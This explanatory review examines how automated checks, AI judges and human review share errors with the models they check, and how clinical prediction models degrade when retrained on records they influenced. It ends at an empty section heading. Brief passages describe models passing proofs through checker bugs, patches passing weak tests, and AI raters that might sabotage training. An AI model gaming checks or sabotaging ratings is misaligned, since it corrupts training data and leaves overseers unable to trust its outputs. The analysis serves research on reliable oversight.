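*The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) reports two small experiments on automated checks. In the first, a simple handwritten-digit classifier trained for ten rounds on simulated feedback that got worse as the classifier did, and its accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.57. When a program corrected errors by looking up the known labels of similar digits, accuracy held at 0.946. Keeping four classifiers and building each new generation from the best two did not help, and accuracy ended at 0.54.

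In the second experiment, Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, trained for five rounds on its own summaries of scientific papers. It used all the summaries, a random selection, or only those that passed a quality filter by sharing enough words with a reference summary. Adapala reports that the model's word-overlap score fell by 3.5% without a filter and by 4.2% with random selection, but rose by 6.6% with the quality filter. The 6.6% rise is measured from a dip after the first round. The filtered model started and finished at 0.1746, so on this measure the filter prevented a decline but produced no gain. Two other automatic scores rose slightly.

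Adapala suggests that language models have a resilience that simple classifiers lack. A simpler explanation is that the filter used reference summaries from outside the loop, while the failing classifier had no outside source. To imitate worsening feedback, the filter also let poor summaries through with a probability of one minus the model's recent average score. Adapala calls this probability small, but at a score of about 0.17 it is 83%. Neither experiment used human feedback, so they are evidence about retraining, not about people.

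### What ties a check to the truth

The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from the least to the most likely to share the model's errors.

| Check | Source of its verdict | What it misses | Do its errors follow the model's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Rules of logic | A proof of the wrong statement | Rarely, unless the model wrote the statement |
| Tests and simulations | Running the program, or an imitation of the system | Untested cases and omitted details | Sometimes, especially if the model wrote the tests |
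| Measured outcomes | What happened afterwards | Slow, hidden or unmeasured effects | Rarely, though the model may learn to game the measure |
| Separate model as judge | That model's training | Mistakes common to both models | Often |
| The model itself | The same training as the output | Its own misconceptions | Usually |

Proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, test every step of a proof against fixed rules, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. But they don't check whether the formal statement was translated correctly from ordinary mathematics. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula can look right and mean something else. One benchmark problem included a condition that nothing could satisfy. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the theorem without doing the intended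 mathematics.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic searches for such defects over about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The searches produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 were confirmed mechanically, for example by a counterexample. The versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms, so these numbers do not give an error rate. A model trained to produce accepted proofs can also exploit faults in the software that checks them. At least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because of a bug in older versions of Lean. Lean (2026) reports fixing another bug that let false theorems pass, and warns that one malicious proof could have fooled both Lean and a second, independent checker, which had a different bug.

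### Tests and simulations

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can't reveal a fault that none of the inputs triggers. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to change how a program passes on a database password. The new method accepts only text, but the tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed even though they failed to convert other kinds of password.

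Yu and colleagues used language models to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests are right, a training set of every patch that passed the original tests would have a contamination rate of about 20%.

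Tests can also be too strict. In an example from *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a program's help message left out one option. A patch added it to the message but earned no reward, because the test required the function to return the text instead of printing it.

Whether tests share the model's errors depends largely on who writes them and when. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently of it. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to expose. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that tests written by language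 models caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the fault.

Simulators imitate systems that are expensive to test directly, and they leave out detail to save time. The missing detail sometimes changes which design is best. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 AI models could tell when it does. They altered one calculation at a time in a simulator of computers that run language models, then built 29 pairs of problems. In each pair, the same design scored best in the altered simulator for both problems, but it was the right choice for only one. Always trusting the altered simulator therefore gave 50% accuracy.

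OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in a pair in 79 of 87 attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 65. Every other model did so in fewer than half. About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. The right design is the one that is best in the unaltered simulator, which is only an approximation.

### Measured outcomes

Measuring real-world results avoids that problem but introduces others. Hwang and colleagues also ran some designs on real hardware. With one workload and two runs, they could identify the best design for response time but not for throughput (work done per second). A developer who needs thousands of training examples can rarely run enough repetitions to settle such close comparisons.

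Outcomes can also depend on human skill. For example, Cursor's measure of whether edits stay in users' code can count an edit with a security flaw as a success because nobody has noticed the flaw. Rejected edits leave no outcome, so this measure can't show which would have worked.

### When two checks share blind spots

A developer can combine two checks and train only on outputs that pass both. Suppose each check misses 20% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, 20% of 20%, or 4%, of wrong outputs pass both. If they miss exactly the same outputs, 20% pass both, and the second check catches no additional errors.

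For cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If both miss rates are 20%, this becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. For the last column below, we assume the model is wrong 10% of the time and the checks never reject a correct output.

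| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong outputs that both miss | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |

The middle rows are realistic. On the AI safety questions that Shi and colleagues used, people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, while the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60. If the same correlations applied to misses, a person would make a better second check than another model with the same miss rate.

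But a check's accuracy can matter more than its independence. If an added check misses 5% of problems, at most 5% can get past both checks, even if the other check makes all the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

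Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. If both models label "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, both are wrong about one of the claims. But if both label only the false claim as true, their answers are consistent, so checking for contradictions won't reveal the error.

### AI judges

A separately trained model can judge essays, advice and other work that no test covers. Developers sometimes use a panel of such judges and treat agreement as evidence of quality. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of n is worth if the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

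n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges (five small models with two styles of instruction each) on choosing the better of two replies. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their correlation was 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. The best single judge did about as well as the panel's majority vote.

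Better judges may share more of their remaining errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

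Extra independent judges improve a panel little if they are often wrong. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the 11-model panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

Some of these shared "errors" may come from the answer key. Kohli's key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It lists disagreement among human raters and unstated conventions as possible causes.

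### Models that review themselves

A model reviewing its own answer has the same training as before, so any improvement has to come from further reasoning or from evidence it hadn't used. After each choice in SIRIS, Hwang and colleagues asked the model to review the choice and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered, without telling it whether it had been right. Over 174 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a net gain of only two correct choices.

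Part of Sol's improvement may have come from reading more. It opened the altered code in 4% of its first attempts but had opened it by the end of 80% of conversations. The researchers did not compare review with a fresh attempt of the same length, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from reconsidering an answer and how much came from looking at the evidence for the first time.

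### Combining human and AI ratings

Developers can combine human and AI review. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues had the AI rate each sentence up to 50 times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They kept the AI's majority verdict when confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human majority, and the combination was right 89.3% of the time. The researchers chose the threshold using the same data they tested it on, which probably inflates the result a little, but the combination beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds.

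People rated only 280 of the 1,918 sentences under this system. They were right on 71.3% of those, and the AI was right on 60.5%. The gain therefore still depends on human skill, because sending these sentences to people would make the labels worse if the raters' accuracy on them fell below 60.5%. The figures also imply that slightly more than half of the AI's errors were above the threshold, so no person would have seen them.

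The AI's help raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, but only one form of help worked well. Showing raters search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's verdict, raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence did worse where the AI was wrong. After the rater pool had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters everything lowered their accuracy.

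Shi and colleagues found that a perfect rule for choosing between human and AI answers would have been right on 78.0% of their questions, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. The rules they tested averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two was more accurate alone. People could correct many of the model's errors, but neither their confidence nor the model's reliably indicated which ones.

### Who decides what to check

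In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that formal checks can greatly reduce what people have to verify. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement but a very long proof. If a program checks the proof, a person only needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. Miranda thinks this approach could extend to most of what people care about, including love. If so, a reviewer's declining ability to follow long arguments would matter much less.

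Even on this view, somebody has to choose the statement to prove, and Miranda considers a valid proof of a wrong statement "worse than no proof at all". Jain and colleagues add that human values change and that people are by definition the authority on their own preferences. They also argue that developers shouldn't fully trust AI raters that might be able to sabotage the process.

Miranda's argument is convincing for mathematics, but much everyday work has no short statement of what would make it correct. A hospital could write a program that compares the doses in a discharge summary with the prescription. Specifying everything the summary should mention would be much harder.

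A human mistake can also affect more examples when checks are automated. A doctor who overlooks a wrong dose approves one bad example, whereas an engineer who leaves doses out of an automatic check lets every wrong dose through. People may also stop practising the skill of writing checks. If a model drafts the check and a person only approves it, the developer depends on human review again, with the same risk of anchoring.

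Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared errors. That still requires people who can label the examples correctly, and expert labels are scarce.

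## Clinical AI retrained on decisions made with its help

Developers can train clinical models on ordinary hospital records, which show what doctors diagnosed, how they treated each patient and what happened next. But once doctors use an AI system, its advice affects what goes into those records. A model later trained on them learns about the earlier system's effects as well as about disease.

### Three ways a prediction changes the record

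In the simplest case, a clinician records the AI's answer as the diagnosis. If software labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia and a busy doctor agrees without looking closely, the doctor records pneumonia whether or not the patient has it. If the patient doesn't have it, the recorded label is false, and a more careful reviewer would have caught the error.

In the second case, a self-defeating prediction, an alert prompts treatment that prevents the predicted event. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues describe an example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025). A model warns that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The record now shows a patient with the warning signs but no event, so the next model learns to treat the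 signs as less dangerous than they are.

The third case is a self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true because it leads doctors to withhold treatment. The same paper describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital doesn't offer ECMO and the patient dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may improve in the meantime, but the hospital won't find out because it no longer tries it on them.

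To compare the three, suppose a model flags 100 patients with the same symptoms, and 30 of them have the predicted condition or would develop it under usual care. (The numbers are invented.)

| Route | What happens | Cases in the record | Is the record true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor records the AI's answer | Doctors accept half of the 70 false alarms | 65 | Not for 35 patients |
| Treatment prevents the event | Doctors save 10 of the 30 | 20 | Yes |
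| Treatment withheld | Half of the other 70 now have the event too | 65 | Yes |

The first and third routes produce identical training data. An audit of the records could find the 35 false diagnoses but no errors in the other two cases, where every entry is accurate. The developer lacks the outcome under usual care in those two cases because nobody observed it.

A more skilled reviewer therefore makes the data more accurate in the first case, while a more skilled doctor makes it more misleading in the second, because the doctor prevents more of the predicted events.

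### When false alarms become labels

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated what happens when a model's false alarms enter its training data. They trained models on 31,269 intensive-care stays of at least 48 hours at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to predict which patients would die (about 10% did).

The simulation processed new patients in batches. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the program changed the recorded outcome to death with probability γ, which represents the clinicians' trust in the model. It left all other outcomes unchanged. The researchers meant this to represent the third route, in which a patient whom doctors wrongly consider terminal might receive palliative care instead of treatment, and die. But the rule fits the first route equally well, with γ as the chance that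 a doctor accepts a false alarm.

After each batch, the researchers retrained the model and reset its alert threshold, aiming for a false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model predicts will die) of 20%. They then tested the model on separate patients whose outcomes the simulation had not changed. With full trust in the model, the false positive rate kept rising with the number of updates.

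A simplified calculation shows why resetting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model flags 180 of 900 patients who would survive, or 20%. If clinicians trust it fully, all 180 are recorded as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors and no apparent false alarms. To bring the apparent rate back to 20%, the developer lowers the threshold until the model also flags 144 of the 720. It now flags 324 of the 900, a true rate of 36%. The true rate rises to 49% after the next round and 59% after the one that follows, while the recorded rate is 20% every time.

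If clinicians catch a share s of the false alarms, so that γ is 1 − s, a true rate of F becomes

0.2 + 0.8(1 − s)F

after the next round. With a catch rate of 80%, the false positive rate settles at 24%. With a catch rate of 30% it settles at 45%, and with no catches it approaches 100%. (This assumes that the developer uses only the newest batch and that retraining doesn't change which patients the model considers riskier than others.)

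Adam and colleagues tested trust levels between 50% and 90% and found that lower trust slowed the growth considerably. When the simulated clinicians didn't follow the model, they used their own judgement, with a false positive rate between 1% and 20%, but their accuracy mattered much less than the model's.

In another version, the simulated clinicians trusted the model less when its false positive rate on the original, uncorrupted training data was higher. This helped with XGBoost but not with a random forest. The random forest's alert threshold rose so much during updating that it raised fewer false alarms on the old data, so the clinicians trusted it more even as it got worse on new patients. Real clinicians would find the model even harder to judge, since they have no uncorrupted records to compare it with.

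### Why AUC can miss the problem

Researchers often summarise a medical model's accuracy with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose four patients who survive have scores of 10, 20, 30 and 45, and two who die have scores of 40 and 60. The patient who died has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs of a death and a survivor, so the AUC is 0.875. If retraining on false deaths raises every score by 25 points, the AUC is still 0.875. But with an alert threshold of 50, the first model raises no false alarms, while the retrained model raises them for two of the four survivors.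 The retrained model also catches a death that the first model missed, but no one decided that this was worth the extra alarms.

Something close to this happened in one of the 2020 experiments. The researchers updated a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted risk factors, about 50 times. Its AUC stayed stable while its false positive rate kept rising.

More flexible models can also get worse at ranking patients by risk. Without feedback, a random forest that the researchers updated every year had a much better AUC than one they trained on the earliest years and never updated. With feedback, the forest they never updated had the better AUC.

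AUC can also give a false warning. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation in which a model's alerts led to treatment that prevented some of the predicted events. The model's measured AUC fell significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model hadn't changed. Each patient whose event was prevented looked like a false alarm. A hospital that relied on this measure might therefore retrain or abandon a model that was working.

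### How the developer updates the model

The amount of old data a developer keeps makes a big difference. In the 2020 study, the false positive rate rose fastest when the researchers made one small adjustment to the model using only the newest batch. Refitting the model on only the past year's patients was also among the worst methods, while refitting it on all the data, including data from before the model was in use, was among the best.

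This conflicts with earlier advice from another team, which used data from the same hospital. They found that refitting on the past year's data worked best, because the model adapted quickly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. Refitting on the past year's data can therefore be one of the worst ways to update a model that has influenced that data.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) looked at other choices a developer can make. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label, and measured how well the models did over repeated updates.

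The alert threshold with the best initial F1 score flagged 19% of survivors. A threshold that flagged 9% had a slightly lower F1 score at first but gave better results in the long run. Model size also mattered, at least when false alarms were common. At an initial false positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it was flexible enough to learn the false labels, though it would have been the better model with clean labels and enough data. At 10%, there was no clear difference between the two.

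Frequent updating did extra harm only when the researchers discarded older data. They showed this most clearly on a non-medical dataset, using models that predicted people's incomes.

In one comparison, a model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, with half of those errors corrected at random, held up considerably better than a model that wrongly flagged 10% and had none corrected, although about the same number of false labels entered the first update. Raising the threshold to reduce false flags removes only borderline errors, while random corrections also remove some that the model is confident about. But clinicians don't correct at random, and if they mostly miss the errors that look convincing, their corrections would help less than this comparison suggests.

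Hospitals often test a new model in a "silent trial", in which it makes predictions that clinicians don't see. A silent trial can't detect any of these effects, because its predictions can't change a diagnosis or a treatment.

### When treatment works

Adam and colleagues deliberately leave the second route, in which a correct alert saves a patient, out of their simulations. Liley, Emerson and colleagues provide a theory of that case in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021). They use the term "naive updating" for fitting a new risk score to the latest records, ignoring the old score's effect on them, and replacing the old score with the new one.

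For example, a group of patients might have a 40% risk of a medical event without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat them if their score is above 30%. The first score is 40%, so doctors treat the group and 10% have the event. After retraining, the score is 10%, so doctors stop treating them and 40% have the event. The scores keep alternating between 40% and 10%, and both are wrong when doctors use them. The paper compares this to flu vaccination, where a successful campaign makes flu look so rare that vaccination seems unnecessary.

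If doctors respond more gradually, the scores can settle down. Suppose the untreated risk is 60%, and treatment reduces it by a proportion equal to half the score. A score of 60% then reduces the risk by 30%, to 42%. Repeated retraining moves the score from 60% to 42%, then to 47%, and then to about 46%, where it stays. The score is then accurate, in the sense that 46% of patients have the event when doctors act on a score of 46%. But patients were better off with the first score, which prompted more treatment and lowered their risk to 42%.

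Liley and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. They assume that the developer fits each score perfectly and uses only the latest period's data, and that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way. They also show that a better method of fitting scores can perform worse in use, which might lead a hospital to reject a real improvement.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, estimated the size of this effect by simulation. They used records of 130,000 critical-care admissions from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and from Beth Israel Deaconess. Their main variable was the effective intervention rate, the share of correct alerts that doctors act on and that prevent the event. They set each model's threshold to catch 90% of recorded events, then measured its specificity, the share of patients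 without the event whom it correctly leaves alone. (Specificity is one minus the false positive rate.)

In the version published in 2023, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. In the preprint, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%, when only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death. AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly stabilised after another retraining or two.

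Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 without intervention, 0.48 when alerts prevented 5% of the predicted deaths and 0.41 when they prevented 50%. The drop of 0.12 at 5% is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and preventing ten times as many increased it only to 0.19.

Another of the simulation's assumptions may explain part of this. It supposed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called safe would die because doctors trusted the model and paid them less attention. If 10% of patients die, as in the 2020 study, this adds about 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the 4 or 5 that the alerts prevent. The patients who die this way look healthy, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must lower its threshold a lot.

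Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. Adam and colleagues describe their own 2020 study as a worst case. The newer simulation is more moderate, but it doesn't show how much prevented deaths would harm the retrained model if there were no neglect.

Their second scenario shows that one model can spoil the training data for another, so a hospital could have this problem even with its first mortality model. The researchers simulated a model that warned of acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, depending on how many deaths the first model had prevented. In the worst case, specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, while AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

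In a third scenario, two models ran at the same time without retraining. When doctors acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed, which made the other model's prediction outdated. This reduced the models' effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

### One hundred real alerts

These simulations all had to assume how often an alert changes what happens to a patient, which a Toronto team tried to measure. CHARTwatch, an early-warning system at St. Michael's Hospital, predicts which patients on the medical wards will deteriorate. It runs every hour and, as *From compute to care* describes, sends high-risk alerts to the phones of doctors and the nurse in charge.

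In a 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts, using clinician surveys and chart reviews to judge how often an alert had prevented deterioration. They then simulated retraining with a range of effective intervention rates. In the setting closest to the real system, the rate was 10% and the model caught 70% of deteriorations. Each retraining changed AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Ten losses of one percentage point, for example, would lower an AUC from 0.80 to 0.70.

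This is the best evidence of the problem's size in a working hospital, and it is more reassuring than the earlier studies. But it is only partly a real-world result, because the team measured the alerts' effects but simulated the retraining. The sample was also small. Even if all 100 alerts counted towards the 10% estimate, the true rate could be from about 5% to 17%. Judging whether an alert prevented something also means guessing what would have happened without it.

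Other figures suggest a larger effect. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024) reports that 1.6% of patients had non-palliative deaths while CHARTwatch was in use, compared with 2.1% before. If the alerts caused the whole difference, they prevented about a quarter of those deaths, whereas a system that catches 70% of events and prevents 10% of those it catches would prevent 7%. The comparison is rough, since death and deterioration are different outcomes and other parts of patients' care may have changed. But if CHARTwatch saves more lives than the 100 alerts suggest, it also distorts its future training data more.

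The Toronto figure is also a change in AUC. In the kidney-injury scenario, a small fall in AUC came with a much larger fall in specificity, so the two studies disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. They still disagree, because AUC fell by almost 10% in the New York simulation after one retraining with an even lower intervention rate. Neither study explains the difference.

### Removing the affected cases

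One remedy is to leave out patients whom the model may have affected. Colacci and colleagues tried removing everyone who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. They concluded that this may reduce the loss of performance.

It can also create a serious bias, because the rule depends on the outcome. Suppose 100 patients share the same recorded symptoms, and 30 of them would deteriorate under usual care. The model sends an alert for all 100. Doctors change the treatment of the 40 who look sickest. Of those 40, 20 would have deteriorated under usual care, and the change prevents this in 5. The table shows what risk of deterioration the next model would learn from these patients under different rules.

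| Patients removed | Patients left | Deteriorated | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Those with an alert who did not deteriorate | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Those whose treatment changed | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| All those with an alert | 0 | 0 | No estimate |

The correct figure is 30%, so in this example the developer does best by removing no one. If treatment had prevented most of the events, removing no one would have been much worse. AUC would probably not reveal the error in the second row, because high-risk patients whose scores rise to 100% are still at the top of the list and the order barely changes.

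Doctors choose whom to treat partly by signs missing from the model's data, such as how ill someone looks, so the patients they leave untreated are healthier than their records suggest. This is a flaw in the third rule, even though that rule sounds more precise.

Removing everyone with an alert avoids both biases, because the alert depends only on information the model already has. The rule therefore doesn't favour healthier or sicker patients among those with the same recorded symptoms. In the 2020 study this crude method worked best, and nearly matched an ideal method that removed only the false labels. It also did best on the intensive-care data in the 2022 study, where a more complex method that gives suspect examples less weight worked well too. On two non-medical datasets, the researchers tested three techniques for picking out individual false labels. Labels corrupted by the model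 were harder to find than random errors, and on the credit-risk dataset none of the techniques did better than chance at finding them.

Removing flagged patients from the new data leaves the developer with no new information about high-risk patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the model flags 70 of them along with 180 survivors, removing those 250 leaves 30 deaths among 750 patients. Mortality in the new data falls from 10% to 4%, and the remaining deaths are the ones the model failed to predict. The only training data on obviously sick patients then comes from before the model was in use, so it won't reflect any later improvements in their treatment.

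Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients in proportion to the intervention rate, and separately tried telling the model which patients an earlier prediction had affected. Neither method fully restored performance. Both also require a record of which predictions doctors acted on, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* urges health systems to start keeping one. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes pausing retraining automatically when too much of the data shows AI influence. According to the paper, no hospital system is known to do this, and clinicians may see the tagging of AI-influenced data as surveillance.

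### Replacing Scotland's SPARRA score

Scotland had to deal with this problem when it developed a new version of SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for almost the entire population, and general practitioners (GPs) can use it to arrange extra care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. Throughout that period, GPs had access to version 3, which dates from 2012–13.

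Suppose version 3 predicts a 60% risk for patients with a certain condition, and extra care from their GPs reduces it to 40%. Version 4 then learns a risk of 40%. If it replaces version 3, GPs may stop providing the extra care, and the risk goes back up to 60%.

The team proposed that GPs "could receive" the higher of the two scores, so in this example they would still see 60%. The team found that this mildly reduced AUC and made the scores slightly less accurate as probabilities. Those losses are acceptable because the method avoids withdrawing care from people who need it. But it also preserves any overestimates of risk from version 3, and it would become awkward over time, since version 5 would have to be compared with both of its predecessors, one of which would by then be very old.

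Public Health Scotland also planned to avoid repeated retraining. It would calculate new version 4 scores every month but leave the model unchanged, as it had done with version 3 for a decade. In the team's tests, a fixed model predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015. Keeping the model fixed prevents a feedback loop from forming through frequent updates, but an old model can miss people whom a newer one would find. The 50,000 people whom version 4 ranked as most at risk included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than version 3's top 50,000 did.

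### Records that AI helps to write

The models discussed so far predict events, but hospitals also use AI to write notes and reports, which later models may train on. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if nobody checks these documents.

Researchers first trained models on real medical text, then trained each new generation only on text generated by the previous one, for four generations. Each generation started from the same general-purpose model, so that any decline came from the data and not from accumulated training. When they did this with 216,307 radiology reports and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the number of different words in the generated reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. By the fourth generation, a sample of the reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules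 or fractures.

A second experiment used a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Every generation was trained on the same 9,781 real images, paired with the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that listed no acute findings when the patient had a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Using real images did not prevent this, because training rewarded the model for matching the reports it was given.

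This is a much harsher test than hospital practice, where records still contain decades of human writing and clinicians edit many AI drafts before signing them. As with model collapse in general, the damage depends heavily on discarding the original data. When He and colleagues mixed real data back in, the decline slowed, and it slowed further with more real data. Generating more synthetic text did not prevent the decline.

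Two doctors also edited 100 discharge summaries from the four generations until they were clinically acceptable. They rewrote 57% of the text from the first generation, which was trained on real summaries, and an average of 88% from the third and fourth. Output this bad would be hard for any reviewer to miss. The researchers used the edits to measure quality and did not train the next generation on them, so the experiment shows how quality declines without review, but not how good review has to be to prevent the decline.

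A hospital would more plausibly face a weaker version of the same problem, in which doctors correct obvious errors but overlook omissions. If an AI draft leaves out a small nodule and the radiologist doesn't add it, the signed report becomes a training example of a normal scan.

### Clinicians whose skill never changes

None of these studies examines clinicians losing skill as the model is retrained. The 2020 simulation varies how much clinicians trust the model, and in one version their trust changes over time, but their error rate stays the same. The 2022 study assumes that clinicians never intervene. In the theory of naive updating, doctors respond to a given score in the same way in every period. The New York and Toronto simulations use fixed intervention rates, and the experiment on AI-written records has no clinicians in the loop. The colonoscopy study measured doctors' performance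 after exposure to AI but did not retrain a model.

If doctors' skills declined, they would catch fewer false alarms on the first route, so more would become labels. On the third route, a doctor less able to challenge a hopeless prognosis would withhold treatment more often.

The second route is harder to predict. Doctors who rely on alerts might respond to them more consistently and so prevent more events, which would make the model's warning signs look less dangerous. They might also miss more patients who trigger no alert. The 1% neglect rate in the New York simulation comes closest to representing this, but it stays the same however long the doctors have used the model.

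Hospitals could easily misread such changes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that when clinicians' actions closely match a model's scores, the clinicians may be relying on the model sensibly or too much.

One proposal does account for clinicians' skill changing over time. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) suggest learning from cases where clinicians override an AI recommendation, while estimating how capable each clinician is in each area of medicine. They describe three clinicians who receive the same recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's test results and accepts it. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts it because she accepts 95% of all recommendations.

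An ordinary preference model would count two decisions for the drug and one against, although only the first clinician's decision gives much evidence about whether the recommendation was right. If many clinicians avoided the drug because they were unsure how to use it, the system might stop recommending it, even if its original recommendation was correct. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

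The formula is the standard preference model, except that it multiplies the gap between the values of two options by a number β, which increases with the clinician's capability. If the better option is worth two points more, a clinician with a β of 1 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.25 chooses it 62% of the time. In this model, less capable clinicians therefore choose more randomly. That fits a confused clinician, but not one who accepts almost all of the AI's suggestions, because her choices are highly predictable. A clinician who depends on the AI would probably behave similarly, and the formula would need a separate term for the influence of the AI's suggestion.

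The proposal came out of work in a functioning health service, but the paper reports no results from it. There is also little evidence about how much a clinician's label is worth compared with an AI's. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) looked at clinical models trained on scores from AI judges, and found no prospective study that had isolated the effect of using those scores instead of clinicians' labels.

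## A worked model of reviewer skill and model error

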